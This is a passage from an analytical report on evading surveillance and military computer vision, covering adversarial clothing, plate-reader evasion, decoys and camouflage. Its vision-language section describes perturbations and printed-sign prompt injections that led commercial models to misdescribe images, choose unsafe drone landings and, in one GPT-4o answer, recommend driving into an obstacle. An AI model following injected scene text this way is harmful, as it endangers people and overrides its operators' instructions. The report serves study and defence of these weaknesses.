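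Wang, Long and colleagues also had the design made into real clothes. These hid the wearer more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In digital tests on other detectors, a pattern computed on YOLOv8 worked 97.2% of the time on FCOS, which has a different design, but only 63.2% of the time on YOLO26, a 2026 model from the same family as YOLOv8.

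The 2025 experiment by Zhang, Hu and colleagues is the most demanding physical test of clothing designed to evade visible-light cameras. They printed one pattern on a shirt and trousers, filmed two people turning in circles, and ran the frames through the Faster R-CNN detector. The clothes evaded the undefended detector in 96% of frames, and each of nine versions with different published defences in at least 65%. They had computed the pattern with full knowledge of the undefended detector and two of the defended versions, but not the other seven.

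Clothes designed only to fool the undefended detector succeeded 5.5% of the time against a version that had undergone adversarial training. The combined pattern, which also took the defences into account, succeeded 64.8% of the time. The clothes were least effective from the side, where the camera sees less fabric.

The team's success measure favours the attacker. An attack succeeded if no box labelled "person" had a confidence above 0.5 and overlapped the true box around the person by at least half of the two boxes' combined area. If the detector drew a box around only the wearer's head and shoulders, 50 centimetres high on a person 180 centimetres tall, the overlap would be 0.28 and the attack would count as a success, even though a guard watching the screen would still see a box on the intruder. The physical test also compared four computed sets of clothes with one another, not with ordinary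 clothes.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) shows that specially made clothing can, at least some of the time, defeat thermal cameras, which had seemed a harder target because ink barely changes a surface's temperature. Volunteers stood in the same positions in three kinds of clothing while a thermal camera sent images to the YOLOv9 detector. The detector missed them 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors when they wore the adversarial clothes, compared with 27% and 23% in clothes with a random thermal pattern and 7% and 8% in ordinary clothes. These controls make the result more convincing than most in the field. When testing different viewing angles, however, the team set the confidence threshold at 0.7, which makes a detector easier to evade than a threshold of 0.5.

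Combining visible and thermal cameras does not necessarily prevent evasion. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five volunteers, in groups of two to four, wore clothes computed to fool both kinds of camera at once. They evaded several detectors that merge visible and thermal images in different ways. This line of work is probably the more worrying one for a military base, because guards rely on thermal cameras at night, when people are least likely to notice strange-looking clothes.

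### Claims for anti-surveillance clothing

Artists and small companies have turned this research into garments, and press accounts often overstate the test results. Simon Weckert's shirt, the best-known example of 2026, was a response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square and underground station in Berlin, where software classifies the behaviour of passers-by as normal or suspicious. The design magazine Dezeen wrote in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that the shirt "cannot be detected using AI video systems".

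In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) claims much less. He developed and tested the shirt's pattern against open-source YOLO detectors, and says the result depends on the model, distance, angle and lighting. He gives no success rate and no distance at which the shirt works. He photographed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor but did not test it on the police system. He says the authorities keep that system's manufacturer secret, and that the shirt is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity.

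Two reporters have seen a "digital camouflage" shirt hide a person from object-recognition software. For 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Jason Koebler held the shirt in front of him while facing a camera running the software. The box labelled "PERSON" disappeared, then came back when he took the shirt away. Hiding someone behind a shirt held flat is easier than hiding someone wearing it, because a worn shirt folds and moves with the body. A Gizmodo reporter got the same result with a similar detector that runs in a web browser, while people in the background kept their boxes.

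Weckert trained his pattern with the software that Hu and colleagues released for AdvTexture, so the AdvTiles comparison is a rough guide to how well his might work. In that comparison, AdvTexture hid a person from YOLOv5 in 39.1% of digital images when it covered part of the clothing and in 96.9% when it covered all of it. A patterned shirt worn with plain trousers presumably falls in between. At 9 metres, the partial version did only 7 points better than random camouflage.

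Other makers rely on the same kind of test. The Italian company Cap_able knits computed patterns into its clothes and tests them on YOLO, according to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) describes security professional Bill Swearingen's project, which tests patterns on ten surveillance models. In June 2026, the project still had the goal of trying the printed fabric on physical cameras.

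Swearingen later tested one of his patterns against a commercial camera. In August 2026, he and the car channel Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in the pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, an American company that leases plate readers to police forces, shops and residents' associations. TechSpot quoted him as saying, "We proved it was effective." They had not yet published their video, and it is unclear from his statement whether the camera missed the car, misread its plate or mislabelled its type.

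Such designs can also stop working when face-detection algorithms change. Between 2010 and 2013, Adam Harvey created make-up and hairstyles that defeated the leading algorithm of the time. Harvey now writes in *CV Dazzle* that the security industry abandoned that algorithm between about 2013 and 2016 and that the original looks no longer work. Someone who copies them today would be conspicuous without being protected from detection.

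### Number plates

A number plate reader first finds the plate and then reads its characters, so an attacker can make it either miss the plate or misread the characters. The software saves each reading with a time and place.

The American YouTuber Benn Jordan brought such attacks to a wide audience with his video *Breaking The Creepy AI in Police Cameras*, released on 26 August 2025. He built his own camera rig, put printed noise patterns over a custom plate and tested them at low speed. According to a machine transcript on Coconote, he tested the patterns against Rekor, YOLO, Plate Recognizer and OpenALPR. Many patterns worked and others failed, but he gave no overall success rate.

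Later accounts of the video overstate what it shows. The digital-rights group EFF wrote that Jordan's noise "completely prevented Flock devices" from recognising his plate, but the video contains no such test, and Jordan says in it that his lawyer advised against showing any Flock hardware. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* calls the patterns invisible, but those in the test were visible enough for Jordan to joke about passing them off as mud. In the transcript, he presents invisibility as the aim for a final version.

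In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), Kalidasu and Ganapathy printed a patterned border that fits around a number plate and leaves the plate itself uncovered. They had full knowledge of their target, an open-source reader called fast-alpr, and trained the pattern on only 240 photographs of one car. They then photographed the car from a grid of positions in different light. Correct reads fell by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sun. A second border, designed to make the reader output a particular false number, succeeded in 13.8% of images, though that number differed from the real one by only two characters.

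At night with a camera flash, the first border increased correct reads by 35% instead of reducing them. Number plates reflect light back towards its source, so the flash made the plate stand out, while the pattern probably helped the detector find the right area. This matters for real systems because the police-car camera that Jordan took apart has infrared emitters for reading plates at night. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test infrared cameras or any commercial reader, and they withheld their code to avoid helping anyone attack commercial readers.

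Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all of that code, and the attack cost less than $100, excluding the evaluation. The only obstacle left for an unskilled attacker is getting access to the model. Kalidasu and Ganapathy assume that the attacker already has the plate reader's parameters, which an open-source project publishes but a company does not.

Halving the number of correct reads would still leave a detailed record of a regular driver's movements. Schneier (2025), in *Flok License Plate Surveillance*, describes a lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, in which one plaintiff learned that cameras had logged his car 526 times between mid-February and early July. A 49.2% reduction would leave about 267 records, or nearly two a day. Flock's system also records the type of vehicle, bumper stickers and damage, according to The Decoder. It can also follow cars without plates, according to the title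 of another post by Schneier (2026), *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*.

The opposite attack floods the database with false records. The designer Kate Rose printed pictures of number plates on clothes, and plate readers log them as passing cars, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. The false records waste storage and analysts' time, but they do not hide the wearer's own car.

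The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, made knowingly altering or obscuring a number plate a second-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to 60 days in jail. It had previously been a traffic infraction. Buying or owning a device that obscures plates is also a second-degree misdemeanour, making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour, and using one to commit a crime or escape arrest for it is a felony. No legislator voted against the bill, according to the Florida Senate.

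Florida's law covers more than whether a person can read the plate. It bars putting material "onto or around any license plate" that interferes with the plate's detectability or with the ability to record its details. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas because it covers no part of the plate. That argument would probably fail in Florida, since the law there seems to bar a border that reduces detection.

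### Security failure or protection from tracking

Police forces see all these methods as ways to escape responsibility. The police department in Casselberry, Florida, said the new law would help it catch hit-and-run drivers, toll evaders and car thieves, and would keep plates readable for automated systems, according to WOGX's *New Florida license plate law*. An official quoted in Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* thought it very likely that a terrorist group or rogue state would use such a technique in an attack. The official was predicting an attack, not describing one that had happened, but guard forces still need to test their cameras against patterned clothes before an intruder wears them.

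Opponents of the cameras argue that the public never agreed to them. Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, says people can refuse website cookies but may not even know that a camera is there. EFF presents counter-surveillance as self-defence against American immigration raids, though it advises people not to alter their number plates. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) objects that Florida's law guarantees companies such as Flock a clear view of every car.

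Evasion is easier to justify with clothes than with number plates. A plate exists to identify a vehicle that can kill people, and drivers accept it as a condition of using the road. Jordan himself says he doesn't mind officers reading his plate, but he objects to a private company storing every sighting in a database that police can search without a warrant. Limiting how long companies may keep the records would address that complaint without hiding anyone's plate. Pedestrians have no comparable duty to be readable by a machine, and Weckert's complaint that outsiders cannot test Berlin's system would still apply even if every officer obeyed the law.

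The technology works the same way for a burglar and a dissident, but guards and protesters should interpret the evidence differently. A garment that works in 60% of views is a serious weakness for a guard force, because one missed intruder may be enough, but it protects a protester poorly, because a single detection can expose them. Even if it works 90% of the time per camera, someone who passes 20 independent cameras has only a 12% chance of evading them all, and a person can still watch the video later.

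## Attacks on systems that use vision-language models

The detectors and plate readers used with street cameras return boxes, labels or characters. A vision-language model gives text answers to written questions about an image, so an analyst can ask whether any truck in a picture is towing a gun, even if nobody has trained a detector for towed guns. Such a model can also read signs and labels in the picture, so an opponent can attack it with words as well as with altered pixels.

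### How an image reaches the language model

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the common design as:

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the image $I$ into vectors, and $f_t$ does the same for the text prompt $p$. The language model $f_l$ combines the two and generates the answer $y$. Many encoders are vision transformers, which produce one vector for each tile of the image. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel tiles gives 256 vectors. The language model processes these alongside the vectors for the prompt.

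When a vision-language model uses a separate image encoder, its language model receives the encoder's output vectors instead of the pixels. If a perturbation shifts those vectors from ones typical of a tank to ones typical of a tractor, the language model will probably describe a tractor, fluently, in detail and without hedging.

An attacker can also place written words in the scene without calculating a perturbation, because the image encoder's vectors also represent any text it can recognise. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes two effects. The model may treat the words as evidence of what the picture shows, as with a false unit marking on a truck, or as an instruction, as with a sign with landing directions for a drone.

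### Handwritten labels

The weakness to written text was discovered in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms. One responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* explains that activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper.

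Later models are also vulnerable to misleading labels. *SCAM* (2025) tested labels handwritten in real scenes and labels inserted digitally. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 99 models, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of misleading stickers and household robots. The real and digital labels reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Digital tests are therefore a better guide to real-world attacks for labels than for computed patches, presumably because words stay legible after printing and blurring that would ruin a fine pattern.

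### Perturbed pictures and commercial models

To compute a perturbation, the attacker usually chooses a target picture $x_t$ and alters the source picture $x$ until an encoder gives the two similar vectors:

$$\min_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\big(f_v(x+\delta),\, f_v(x_t)\big) \quad \text{with every change in } \delta \text{ at most } \epsilon$$

These attacks resemble impersonation attacks on face matching, but with a whole scene in place of a face. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes them using only the vision encoder and tests them on four small open models. Attackers can't access the encoders inside commercial models, so they use public ones as surrogates.

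In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public versions of CLIP to craft perturbations. Their method scores a perturbation by its average similarity to the target across encoders and randomly cropped views, minus a penalty for variance. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three encoders and another scores 0.6 on all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.63, but subtracting its variance of 0.14 leaves 0.49, so the second scores higher overall and should transfer better.

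The attack changed brightness by at most 16 levels out of 255 and was computed without querying the commercial models. Each image took about four minutes on one graphics card. An attack counted as a success if the target model's descriptions of the altered picture and the attacker's chosen picture were similar enough for another language model to score them above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and averaged 77.1% over ten commercial models. With a limit of 8 levels, the average over six of them was 47.7%.

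Analysts would more often ask a specific question than request a description. On a standard set of questions about pictures, the attack reduced the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. Nie and colleagues also asked newer models to screen pictures for violence, illegal activity and two other kinds of unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% before and 1.0% after. The screening test is the closest of these to surveillance, where an operator might use a model to flag fights.

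To find the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered one region at a time with a grey square and asked an open model to describe what remained. They then concentrated the perturbation on the regions that changed the answer most when covered. Without querying the target models, they succeeded on 93% of 100 images with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Probing the target itself raised these rates by four to six percentage points, but took 121 queries and cost 15 to 21 US cents per image.

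Those rates depend heavily on how success is scored and on how much the attacker may change the image. The table gives results for the version of the attack that queried the target model. A higher match score requires a description closer to the target picture.

| Largest change, in brightness levels | Match score required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
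| 16 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Human judges checked 300 answers from the query-free attack and accepted almost as many as the automatic scoring did, so the lowest score is a meaningful standard. But a description can match the target picture and still mention the original subject. In one example from Nie and colleagues, the source picture showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, and some added the boat maker's name. An attacker trying to hide a launcher would fail if the model described livestock on one.

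The two studies also report different results for the same model. An earlier method called M-Attack fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9% of images in the tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy and on 42.8% in those by Nie and colleagues, even though the latter used the stricter match score and the same limit on changes to the images. The studies used different surrogates, which may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a success rate measured in one laboratory only weakly predicts the rate in another.

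Attacks that use surrogates trained without any text can also be partly effective. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) computed perturbations on three ordinary image classifiers and tested them on five commercial models, including GPT-4o. The best earlier method in the comparison lowered average accuracy from 79% to 57%, and the paper's own method lowered it further. Any wrong label counted as a success.

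All these attacks alter an image file after the camera has recorded it. Averaging neighbouring pixels cut the success rate of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on GPT-5 from 94% to 56% in a test on 50 images. Blur from distance and the lens would probably weaken a printed version too. JPEG compression made almost no difference. The method therefore suits pictures that an opponent supplies, such as photographs that an intelligence agency collects from social media, better than it suits a drone's own video.

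### Signs that misdirect drones and robots

An attacker who uses a sign does not need access to the image file. Burbano and colleagues, whose work was partly funded by the US Air Force's research office, tested signs on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5-8B. In their method, a separate language model proposes short phrases, and the attacker tries them on the target model. Software then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works across a set of images. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images that were not used in the search.

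| Wrong answer the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone picks an unsafe roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| A drone takes a civilian car for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| A self-driving car takes an action the attacker chose | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes even without a sign, so the sign raised its rate of mistakes in the driving task by only 18 percentage points. Nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes came from the sign. The wording of the sign mattered most. In the landing task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours misled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and the full method 72.8%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also misled the model in the driving task, which could help an attacker avoid notice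 where few passers-by read the language.

These were still images. In a flight simulator, where the view changed as the drone approached, a sign labelling a debris-covered roof as safe led the drone to choose that roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

The physical trial used a small robot car indoors, with a second robot car blocking its way. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4.3% of photographs without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.1% with it beside the obstacle. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended it because the sign suggested that it was safe. The trial is good evidence that printed words can still mislead a model when a real camera photographs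 them at short range in varying light, but it provides little evidence about a drone at 100 metres.

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's task and its written instructions, and can query the same model beforehand. That is plausible for a commercial product but much less so for a military one. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops most of these assumptions. Its attacker has no access to the deployed system and does not know what the user will ask. The paper reports that the signs still worked across ten models, in simulated and real settings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studied models in wearable devices. In its digital tests, injected text was most effective when the model had to make a judgement or recommend an action, such as whether stairs were safe or which exit to take, as a model used for targeting or route planning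 would also have to do.

A vision-language model has to judge which words in a scene apply to it. A drone that ignored all writing would be safe from adversarial signs but would miss real warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model turned right because of an advertisement and, in another scene, drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

### Military and police image analysis

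Little public information exists about where armed forces and police use vision-language models to interpret images. Burbano and colleagues simulated a police drone running CloudTrack, a research system in which an ordinary detector proposes candidate cars and a vision-language model picks the one that fits a written description. The attack put the police department's name on a civilian car. In the example they describe, the real patrol car had no clear markings, so a human searcher might also have picked the wrong car. The attack resembles ordinary deception with false insignia, except that when a drone works alone, nobody else checks its choice.

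Vision-language models may reach the field through commercial products before any ministry builds its own. Burbano and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models because several commercial drone controllers already let customers use them. *GeoThreat* (2026) applies targeted transfer attacks to models that interpret remote-sensing images, which are closer to the material used in intelligence work than the everyday photographs in most of these tests.

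To estimate the risk to a particular system, an outsider would need to know whether it uses a public encoder, how much it shrinks each image, what instructions it gives the model and whether a separate detector checks the model's answer. Agencies have good reasons to keep these details secret. No published trial appears to have tested either kind of attack on a vision-language model in military or police use.

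Image resolution limits how small the lettering on a sign can be. If a letter must be about 10 pixels tall for the model to read it, it would have to be 3 metres tall to be readable in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. In drone video with 5.6 centimetres to the pixel, as in one of the decal simulations described earlier, 56 centimetres would be enough, and a crew could paint letters of that size on a roof.

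### Whether more capable models are harder to fool

Some newer models resist older attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether small OpenAI models could tell if a picture and a caption matched after an attack on the pair. One established attack fooled GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini about 69% of the time, but GPT-5 Nano only 33% and GPT-5 Mini 47%. Size did not help in the same way, since GPT-5 Mini is larger than GPT-5 Nano but was fooled more often.

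Longer reasoning has not helped much either. With GPT-5.5, the success rate of the attack by Nie and colleagues rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, and extra effort did not consistently protect Claude Opus 4.8. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured a success rate of 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and 64% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 images. Longer reasoning probably helps little because it starts from the encoder's output, so if those vectors already describe the wrong scene, the model mostly builds on the error.

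A more capable model can be either more or less vulnerable to attacks that use written words. *SCAM* reports that a larger language model behind the encoder makes false labels less effective. Burbano and colleagues found GPT-4o easier to misdirect than the much smaller InternVL, and attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading, since a model has to read a sign to follow it. Both findings may be right, because recognising that a note on an apple is only a note is a different skill from deciding whether to obey a sign. Neither finding establishes how the 2026 models would respond to signs like those in the robot trial.

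Attack methods have improved alongside the models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that image attacks in 2023 succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard and 45% on GPT-4V. Those figures are not directly comparable with later ones, but Nie and colleagues tested old and new methods with the same three surrogate models and the same limit on changes to the image. M-Attack, published in 2025, succeeded 29.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, while their own method succeeded 77.2% of the time. An agency that had tested GPT-5.4 only with M-Attack would have thought it far safer than it was.

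## Ordinary camouflage and decoys compared with computed patterns

Gilmer and colleagues apply the term "adversarial example" to any input that an attacker designs to make a model fail, so it can cover not only a computed pattern but also a coat of white paint. The best-known attempts in the war in Ukraine are similarly crude, such as using old tyres to hide bombers from software. An opponent has little reason to compute a pattern if these methods work.

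### Tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base repeatedly. Some observers thought the tyres were cheap armour, but the defence news site TWZ argued that their likely purpose was to confuse missiles that find their targets by matching images.

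Near the end of its flight, such a missile scans the ground with an infrared camera and compares the image with a stored library. It sends out no signal while searching, and radio jamming doesn't affect the camera. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which work this way. Rubber probably warms and cools differently from a metal wing, so tyres could change the infrared image as well as the visible one.

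In September 2024, Schuyler Moore told an event that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). Moore was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Her main concern was the time it takes to respond, and she wanted users near the front to be able to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

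TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents Moore's remarks as confirmation of its theory. They are good evidence that a senior American official took the problem seriously. But in the remarks it quotes, she named no model, gave no error rate, and spoke of computer vision in general rather than of any missile. Nobody has shown publicly that the tyres made a real weapon miss.

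Ukraine's largest strike on the bomber fleet doesn't settle the matter. On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked several bases with small drones smuggled into Russia by truck. Janes, a defence intelligence company, analysed video and satellite images in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Ukraine said it had hit 41. Four of the destroyed aircraft were Tu-95s from a regiment based at Engels, where the tyres first appeared.

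The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that the warhead went off automatically at the designated target. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025) quotes another part of the statement, in which the SBU described a combination of AI algorithms and manual control. Janes thinks operators probably steered the final approach by hand. In these passages, the SBU described navigation but did not say whether any drone recognised an aircraft by sight.

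Neither Janes nor Firstpost mentions tyres, so the strike is not evidence that tyres failed, or even that the aircraft had any on them. Tyres would have made little difference where a pilot was watching the video, because a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

### Zebra stripes on trucks

In June 2026 Russian trucks began to appear with white stripes over their dark green paint and on their wheels. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* compares the stripes to the tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when navies painted ships in clashing patterns to make their distance and movement hard to judge.

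Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas gives a different reason why the paint might work now. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he says the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the model learned from. The painter doesn't need a copy of the model or a surrogate, and only has to guess that the model's developers never collected pictures of striped trucks. Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly, until the developers retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Another specialist, De Cubber, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database would certainly affect its detector. Both reasoned from how detectors work and cited no trial on these trucks.

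Sceptics raise two technical objections in United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. The first is that recognition software doesn't estimate distance and movement as naval gunners did. This is true, but it rules out only the paint's original purpose, which Humphreys's explanation doesn't depend on. The second objection, that thermal cameras don't detect the pattern, is more serious for a drone that carries one. An expert quoted by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, adds that the result depends on how the drone combines data from its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

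The paint also has no effect on whether a person recognises a truck. *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026) reports that many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions. The drones described in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* could memorise the image of a target and follow it, but they could not tell one kind of target from another without human help. Stripes would not stop such a drone, because a person would already have chosen the target, and their high contrast might help the drone keep its lock. They would matter more against software that picks out trucks itself. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* says that the paint is a response to Ukraine's Hornet drones, which use "AI-assisted targeting" in the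 last phase of flight. That phrase could describe either kind of software.

### Decoys

Decoys are meant to cause false positives rather than false negatives. At Engels-2, Russia painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac beside a real one. At a naval base, it painted the outline of a submarine and added a fake sail, the tower on a submarine's back. TWZ thinks the purpose was to draw missiles that use imaging to find targets away from the real ones. Again, no public evidence shows that these decoys diverted a missile.

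Flying decoys have a clearer record, though mostly against air defences that rely on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes Russia's foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo, so they look enough like an armed Shahed drone for defenders to treat them as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms sent at Ukraine.

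A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker, but one who uses Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drone spends a quarter as much as the attacker. The decoys are worth sending only while the defender lacks a cheap way to shoot them down. They don't depend on a weakness in a learned model, since the same echo would mislead a person reading a radar screen.

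Maurin wants armies to aim deception at automated classifiers as well as at commanders. He served at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk and now runs Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench that his side was unsure it still held. Two Russian soldiers occupying the trench came out of a bunker to check. The call worked on people, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects that a decoy might work the first time a system is exposed to its signature, but that a system trained on confirmed examples would label it a fake. Even then, the decoy would use up some of an analyst's attention before the system rejected it.

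Armies are investing in deception without waiting for such evidence. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for the Army's uncrewed vehicles and aircraft. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, November 2026) describes mannequins in Russian trenches. It suggests that AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier but does not report that this has happened.

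Decoys may also become more expensive. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not fool anyone for long, because advanced algorithms would immediately discount it. A convincing decoy would have to reproduce the aircraft's signature and the routine activity around it.

### RAND's audio comparison

None of these field cases includes a computed pattern for comparison. The RAND team that flew a drone over a Jeep made such a comparison using audio. Zhang and colleagues imagined American software that intercepts an enemy's radio traffic, identifies the speaker and transcribes the words. The enemy can alter a recording before transmitting it, but the intended listener must still understand it.

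The computed attack used a method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018, which adds faint noise to a recording so that transcription software outputs a different sentence. The other methods required no knowledge of any model. The team tested all the methods on Mandarin voice clips from 100 speakers, using publicly available speaker-identification software.

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
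|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound data, did about four times as much damage as the computed noise. A 10% reduction, which a human listener could not hear, was enough to lower accuracy significantly.

The comparison is unfair to the computed attack because Zhang and colleagues computed the noise to mislead a transcription model, then tested it on a speaker-identification model. They present this as a best case for the attacker, but it tests whether the attack transfers between two different tasks. Against transcription, the same method worked in all of their trials. In one clip, a listener still heard "we plan on retreating" while the software wrote "continue forward".

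Computed noise was also fragile. When the team played an altered clip into a microphone and sent it by radio, the recording and background noise spoiled the attack. In another radio test, ordinary static alone prevented the software from transcribing even unaltered clips. The RAND report also mentions FAKEBOB, a newer attack designed for speaker recognition. It succeeded in 34% to 68% of transfer tests and 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, but over-the-air tests usually place a loudspeaker next to a microphone in a quiet room. A comparison using FAKEBOB might have ranked the methods differently.

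### The argument from cheaper methods

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attackers often have simpler options than computed attacks. A vandal can knock over a stop sign or put a bag on it instead of altering it slightly to fool a self-driving car, the example researchers often used to justify their work. Knocking the sign over or covering it takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can splash mud on the number plate. An impostor who has to get past both a guard and a camera would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned glasses, because the mask may fool both.

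An attacker can also do nothing and rely on the model's ordinary mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Simulated bad weather alone greatly weakened the overhead car detector described earlier, so waiting for fog may help a crew more than painting a car's roof.

Crude changes can also fool a model trained to resist computed ones. Gilmer's team took a digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training and drew a line at a random angle across each picture. They needed a median of six tries to cause an error, without access to the model's parameters or training data.

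Most evidence about what attackers do comes from commercial computer security. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given little priority to defences against computed attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, the same weakness that Humphreys sees in the striped trucks.

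Apruzzese and colleagues make a stronger claim in their title than their evidence supports. In the 2023 conference slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that any attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese's work for this and adds no new search. A public database is also likely to miss successful military deceptions, because the victim may never notice them and either side would have reasons to keep them secret.

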